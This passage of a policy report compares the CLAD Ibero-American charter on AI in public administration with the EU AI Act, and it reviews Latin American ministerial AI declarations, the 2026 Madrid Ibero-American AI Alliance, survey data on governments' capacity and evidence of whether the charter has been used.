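They need a national law that permits it and approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours. Osborne Clarke's text also contains bans that the charter lacks, including one on inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. This protects public employees more firmly than CLAD's single line on invasive control.

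### Registers, audits and sandboxes

CLAD proposes a national public register of public-sector algorithms. The register could include simple rule-based programs and low-risk systems, and the charter makes no exception for the police. But the charter does not say what an entry should contain. It expects the register and the supervisory authority to let people learn the reasons for decisions, which a register cannot do by itself. A family applying to an agency could learn from an entry that the agency scores applications, but not why their own score was low.

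The EU database covers fewer systems than CLAD's proposed register but should give the public more information about them. It centres on high-risk systems. A public authority has to register its use of one and include a summary of its fundamental rights impact assessment, so the family could read what the agency expected to go wrong. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see. Suppliers who decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk must also register it, but since the Omnibus they no longer have to publish a summary of their reasons. A simple benefits calculator would not appear in the database. An algorithm register along CLAD's lines would cover it, provided that somebody drew up a proper list of fields for each entry.

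CLAD also wants a national authority to supervise, audit and evaluate algorithms. This authority could award quality seals and, if the government wished, examine private companies. The charter mentions periodic evaluation, which is useful because the Act does not require regulators to audit each welfare system at regular intervals. But the charter does not give the authority power to demand documents or halt a system, or require it to be independent of the ministries it audits. Under the Act, market surveillance authorities can demand documents and order corrections. Since the Omnibus, bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain an agency's documents through the market surveillance authorities.

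The two texts also differ on sandboxes, controlled settings where new systems are tested under an authority's supervision. The CLAD Charter recommends testing as early as possible, with participants as representative as possible, and describes sandboxes as places where governments relax the usual rules or procedures. If an agency tests a scoring system on real benefit applications, a family could lose money it needs because of the experiment. The Charter does not discuss applicants' consent or how to remedy such harm.

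Under the Act, the organisation running the test must agree with the authority on a plan that includes a time limit and safeguards. For real-world tests outside a sandbox, it generally needs the participants' informed consent and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. Member states now have until August 2027, a year longer than before, to open at least one sandbox.

### Does the Act neglect public administrations?

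The text of the Act does not support Criado's complaint that it neglects public bodies. Public bodies must carry out an impact assessment that most private companies can skip, and they must register their use of high-risk systems, which private users need not do. Much of Annex III describes the work of government. The transition is also stricter for public authorities, which, unlike companies, have a final deadline for their old systems.

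A better version of Criado's criticism starts from the fact that the Act is mainly a product safety law and puts most of the technical duties on suppliers. It treats a welfare agency largely as a customer with some extra paperwork, and it doesn't require anyone to show that scoring applications is a sensible way to award a benefit. Enforcement against public bodies may also be weak where national law exempts them from fines. Criado was writing in 2024 and could not have known about the Omnibus, but until December 2027 his description matches a welfare agency's experience more closely than it matches the Act's text.

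### What the charter can add in Spain and Portugal

Spanish and Portuguese agencies must follow the Act wherever it conflicts with the charter. For example, an agency could not use CLAD's advice on relaxed rules to avoid the Act's conditions for testing. The charter is most useful to these agencies for systems outside the Act, like the benefits calculator. An official could cite the charter to argue for registering such systems and explaining their results.

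The charter can also support early action on high-risk systems. A manager who wants to assess the scoring system in 2027 rather than 2030 can cite it. But the manager should use the headings in Article 27 for the assessment, because the agency will eventually have to fill them in.

CLAD asks governments to involve users from a system's design through its evaluation, using methods such as surveys and focus groups. The Act imposes no general duty to consult the people a system affects. A welfare agency that followed CLAD's advice might learn from applicants that its form confuses people with irregular incomes. Officials could easily miss this if they assessed the system on their own.

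The charter might even influence national rules on facial recognition. The Act lets each member state decide whether its police may use the exceptions to the ban on live identification in public places. Spanish or Portuguese members of parliament who oppose these exceptions could quote CLAD's view that such systems are unacceptable.

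## Regional declarations, follow-up and actual use

The EU AI Act does not apply to a welfare agency in Paraguay. If the agency's managers want more guidance than the charter gives, they will probably look to agreements between governments in their own region. Latin American and Caribbean ministers adopted four declarations on AI between 2023 and 2026, and in November 2026 the Ibero-American countries agreed to form an AI alliance.

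### What ministers decided in Santiago and Montevideo

The main decision in the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), issued by the first ministerial summit (Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades), was to set up a working group to prepare an intergovernmental AI council for the region. The ministers chose Chile to lead the group and asked it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country promised to name a contact person. The ministers also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF, the regional development bank, to support the group for two years.

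The ministers use UNESCO's Recommendation as their framework. They refer to it five times in the main text and promise to take account of its principles, its Readiness Assessment and its ethical impact assessment. They are much more cautious about law, and agreed only to start analysing whether their countries need new legal frameworks for AI.

A year later, in the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades' *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), the ministers approved a roadmap with five priority areas:

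- governance and regulation
- skills and the future of work
- safeguards for vulnerable people
- the environment, including the climate
- infrastructure

They made the working group permanent, gave it the job of coordinating the roadmap, and passed its leadership from Chile to Uruguay. They also decided to hold an annual summit to check progress. UNESCO and CAF offered to continue as the group's technical secretariat and help pay for the work.

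The intergovernmental council does not appear in the Montevideo Declaration. The ministers may still want one, but a permanent working group is easier to run, because a council would probably need its own statutes and budget.

### What the declarations ask of public agencies

The declarations set very few expectations for the agency in Paraguay. In the Santiago Declaration, the ministers describe states as "los actores privilegiados para normar el desarrollo tecnológico" (the actors best placed to regulate technological development). They want governments to promote innovation, attract investment, teach people about AI and monitor its effect on jobs. In CLAD's terms, nearly all of this is "AI from the administration".

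In one partial exception, the ministers include the public sector among those who must respect human rights when they design or use AI, alongside companies, civil society and research institutions. They call due diligence and assessment of harmful effects a minimum ethical framework. A manager could cite this passage as a reason to assess a system that scores benefit applications. But the ministers do not say who should do the assessment or when, and they offer nothing to a family whose application the agency wrongly refused.

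The text agreed in Montevideo is even less useful to an agency. None of its five areas is specifically about public administration, although governance and the future of work both touch on it. The ministers describe the roadmap as a way to strengthen dialogue and build capacity, and they stress each country's power to set its own policies. An official who has to run an AI system would find the charter far more useful than either declaration.

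Neither text mentions the charter. This is unsurprising for Santiago, where the ministers met four weeks before CLAD approved it. The omission in Montevideo is harder to explain, because the charter was almost eleven months old by then and the ministers wanted to coordinate with other regional initiatives and avoid duplicating work. They named two, eLAC (the digital agenda for Latin America and the Caribbean) and Red GEALC (the region's network on digital government), and could easily have included CLAD.

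One possible reason is that different parts of government attend. Chile's science and foreign ministries prepared the Santiago summit, while CLAD deals mostly with officials responsible for the civil service and administrative reform. This can only be part of the explanation, because AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency, was one of the organisers in Montevideo, and its work overlaps heavily with the charter's subject.

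### From Cartagena to Santo Domingo

The Cartagena Declaration of August 2024, which MinTIC published, is a little closer to the charter's subject. The ministers promised to exchange knowledge and good practice on using AI in the public sector, and to share experience of systems that improve dealings between people and public bodies. These are modest commitments, and the ministers set no date or format for the exchange.

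They also recommended considering guidelines that international organisations in the region had developed. The charter fits that description. However, CLAD is not among the six organisations whose support the ministers acknowledged, which were UNESCO, CAF, the EU, the Inter-American Development Bank, the Organization of American States and the UN's economic commission for the region. (Cuba entered a reservation because some of the six do not represent every country in the region.)

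The third summit on AI ethics took place in Santo Domingo on 25–26 June 2026. According to the OECD's *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, the ministers approved a new roadmap for 2026–2027 with the same five areas and a 12-month timetable. They presented it as a move from planning to implementation. The planned outputs include:

- a regional group of specialists in disinformation and AI
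- a playbook for responding quickly to disinformation
- an open online course on gender and AI
- a regional standard for data infrastructure
- studies and workshops on infrastructure and data sandboxes

The data standard could help a public agency directly, but most of the rest concerns society at large. Gisselle Burbano, who leads UNESCO's work on AI ethics in the region, said in SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026) that she expected the roadmap to produce practical tools for designing and evaluating regulation and other policies. Such tools would help ministries that write AI policy more than offices that use AI. It is unclear whether the ministers in Santo Domingo mentioned the charter.

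Federico Lecumberry, a machine learning professor in Uruguay, pointed out to SciDev.Net that the word "sovereignty" was missing from the agreement. The ministers in Montevideo had used the word, and the idea came up again in Madrid a few months later.

### The Madrid Alliance

On 3 November 2026, Ibero-American ministers agreed to create the Ibero-American AI Alliance, according to the Spanish government's *Los países iberoamericanos acuerdan en Madrid la Alianza Iberoamericana de Inteligencia Artificial* (2026). Membership is voluntary, and countries that join will cooperate on data, language models and computing power.

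The members plan to share data through a federated space, in which each country decides what to share and on what terms, rather than through one regional database. For computing, they intend to match existing capacity with the projects that need it, without necessarily building anything new. For language models, they will work on a shared technical base that each country can adapt. They plan to build on existing projects, such as Spain's ALIA, Portugal's AMALIA, Brazil's SoberanIA and Latam-GPT.

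This last part could help governments act on the charter's call to care for all the region's languages. The Alliance's members want models that handle Spanish, Portuguese and indigenous languages better, and they list public administrations among the intended users. For example, a health service might eventually use such a model to offer a chatbot in Guaraní.

The ministers sent the Alliance to the heads of state and government, who met in Madrid on 4–5 November. The leaders appear to have adopted it, since Triana's report for Cuba's state news agency, *Cumbre Iberoamericana de Madrid acentúa asimetrías* (2026), lists its creation among the summit's main results. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, dissociated himself from the agreements on AI, according to Europa Press's *Líderes iberoamericanos rechazan la "coerción" en la región* (2026). Membership is voluntary, so his objection does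 not stop other countries from joining. It is unclear whether the Alliance's text cites the charter.

Political support for the Alliance may be weaker than the announcement suggests. Ruiz Devesa (*La cumbre del relanzamiento iberoamericano*, 2026) considers the summit a success overall, especially since the previous one, in Ecuador in 2024, ended without an agreed declaration. But he notes that Brazil and Mexico were absent at the highest level and that governments have yet to carry out many of the measures. Brazil's absence matters because SoberanIA is one of the projects the Alliance's members hope to use.

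### Who meets, who reports and who pays

| Initiative | Who meets | Who follows progress | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charter | No known dedicated body | No known reporting system | No known dedicated fund |
| Ministerial summits | Ministers, in principle every year, and a permanent working group | The working group and the summits | UNESCO and CAF offer technical and financial help |
| Madrid Alliance | The countries that join | Still unclear | The countries that join, in money or in kind |

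The ministerial summits have the most developed follow-up, though it has not run to schedule. The next summit was due in 2025 but took place in June 2026, twenty months after Montevideo. Ministers at the 2026 summit again promised to hold summits annually. The first roadmap covered 2024–2025, so it had expired by the time they reviewed it together.

The working group both coordinates and monitors the roadmap, so the governments are largely checking their own work. UNESCO's involvement helps somewhat. In Montevideo, the ministers expressed interest in carrying out its Readiness Assessment in every country of the region, which would give them a common diagnosis. Burbano told SciDev.Net that UNESCO's most important measure is how many countries turn the commitments into actual policies, rather than how many documents they produce, but the summits' results on that measure are still largely unproven.

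Europa Press reports that countries joining the Madrid Alliance must participate actively and make a public contribution, according to their circumstances, under a common governance model. This is a firmer financial commitment than any in the charter. But the Alliance was a month old in early December 2026, so it is too early to know how much members will contribute.

CLAD has no known programme for monitoring how governments apply the charter and no known requirement for them to report on it. There is also no clear evidence of a training course built around the charter. CLAD's council and annual congress could discuss it, but this would be of limited use without information from each country.

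The Ibero-American charter on digital rights, which heads of state and government approved in Santo Domingo in 2023, has had more attention than the CLAD charter. SEGIB's *La Carta Iberoamericana de Principios y Derechos en los Entornos Digitales* (2026) describes how the countries have since worked, with SEGIB coordinating, to produce research, measure the situation, publicise the text and train people. Both charters are voluntary, so lack of legal force cannot explain the CLAD charter's weaker follow-up. Approval at the highest level probably helped the digital rights charter, as did having a secretariat to coordinate the work.

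### Could governments afford to follow the charter?

CLAD had some evidence on this while it was still preparing the charter. In May and June 2023, fifteen national heads of administrative modernisation completed the questionnaire that Criado worked on. Everyone surveyed replied, but fifteen countries is well short of CLAD's full membership.

The officials gave adequate budget an average score of 2.07 and existing legislation 2.13 on a scale from 1 to 7. Both scores are very low, but the gap between them doesn't show that money was the bigger problem, because with only fifteen people answering it amounts to a single point from one official. Eleven officials (73.3%) named regulation as an obstacle. Given the low score for legislation, they probably meant that there was too little regulation, but some may have meant that old procurement or data rules get in the way.

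The results suggest that many governments could not carry out the whole charter, although heads of modernisation have an interest in saying that their budgets are too small. A supervisory authority needs lawyers and engineers, a data office needs permanent staff, and CLAD offered no money for either. Governments with such small budgets could more realistically begin with the cheaper recommendations. A ministry could publish a spreadsheet of its algorithms, or rewrite its refusal letters so that applicants understand the reasons and know how to appeal.

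The shortage of legislation is a better argument for the charter, because officials with few laws to work from can use its Spanish or Portuguese text as a first draft, as long as they add the missing procedures.

Only two of the fifteen officials named vendor control as an obstacle, although independence from suppliers is one of the charter's strongest themes. Governments with almost no budget for AI may not have bought enough of it to become dependent on a vendor. If so, CLAD's warning came at a good time, because it is easier to negotiate the right to move data to another supplier before signing a contract than after.

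These figures are now more than three years old. CLAD could start monitoring the charter cheaply by repeating the questionnaire, since these figures already provide a baseline.

### Has any government used the charter?

There is little evidence that national strategies, laws, guides or algorithm registers in Argentina, Costa Rica, Peru, Chile, Colombia or the Dominican Republic rely on the CLAD charter. No clear case has emerged, though one may still exist. A reliable answer would require searching each country's documents, including ministries' internal guidance, and no published study is known to have done this.

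Some national AI texts do not cite the CLAD Charter because they predate it. Argentina's recommendations on reliable AI date from June 2023. Peru passed its AI law that July, and the Dominican Republic presented its national strategy in October. CLAD approved the charter in November. Chile's updated AI policy and Costa Rica's strategy, both from 2024, and Colombia's 2025 policy would be fairer tests of whether governments cite it.

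Without a count of national documents, the regional declarations are the best available comparison. In Santiago and Montevideo, the ministers cite UNESCO's Recommendation but not the CLAD charter, the OECD principles or the EU AI Act. In Cartagena, they mention UNESCO's Readiness Assessment. UNESCO had an advantage because it supported the summits and supplied tools that governments could use immediately.

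The clearest traces of the charter are in writing about public administration, such as the studies by Páez Arenas and by Rastrollo Suárez and Ferraro. Such work may make civil servants aware of the charter, but we cannot tell from it whether any agency has changed anything because of the charter.

Even a citation would not prove that the charter influenced a strategy, because governments often list international texts at the start and then write whatever they had already planned. An official might also borrow a good idea from the charter without acknowledging it.

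Similar wording can mislead too. The charter's phrase "Gobernanza Inteligente" (smart governance) also appears in the Santiago Declaration, in a list of principles based on UNESCO's. An earlier version of the list in the same declaration has only "gobernanza", so someone evidently added "inteligente". They may have seen a draft of the charter, but the ministers' staff could just as easily have taken the word from academic writing.

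An algorithm register would be equally weak evidence by itself, because a ministry might have copied the ones Amsterdam and Helsinki launched in 2020. The evidence would be stronger if an agency rated its systems by CLAD's own questions, such as whether it could reverse a decision.
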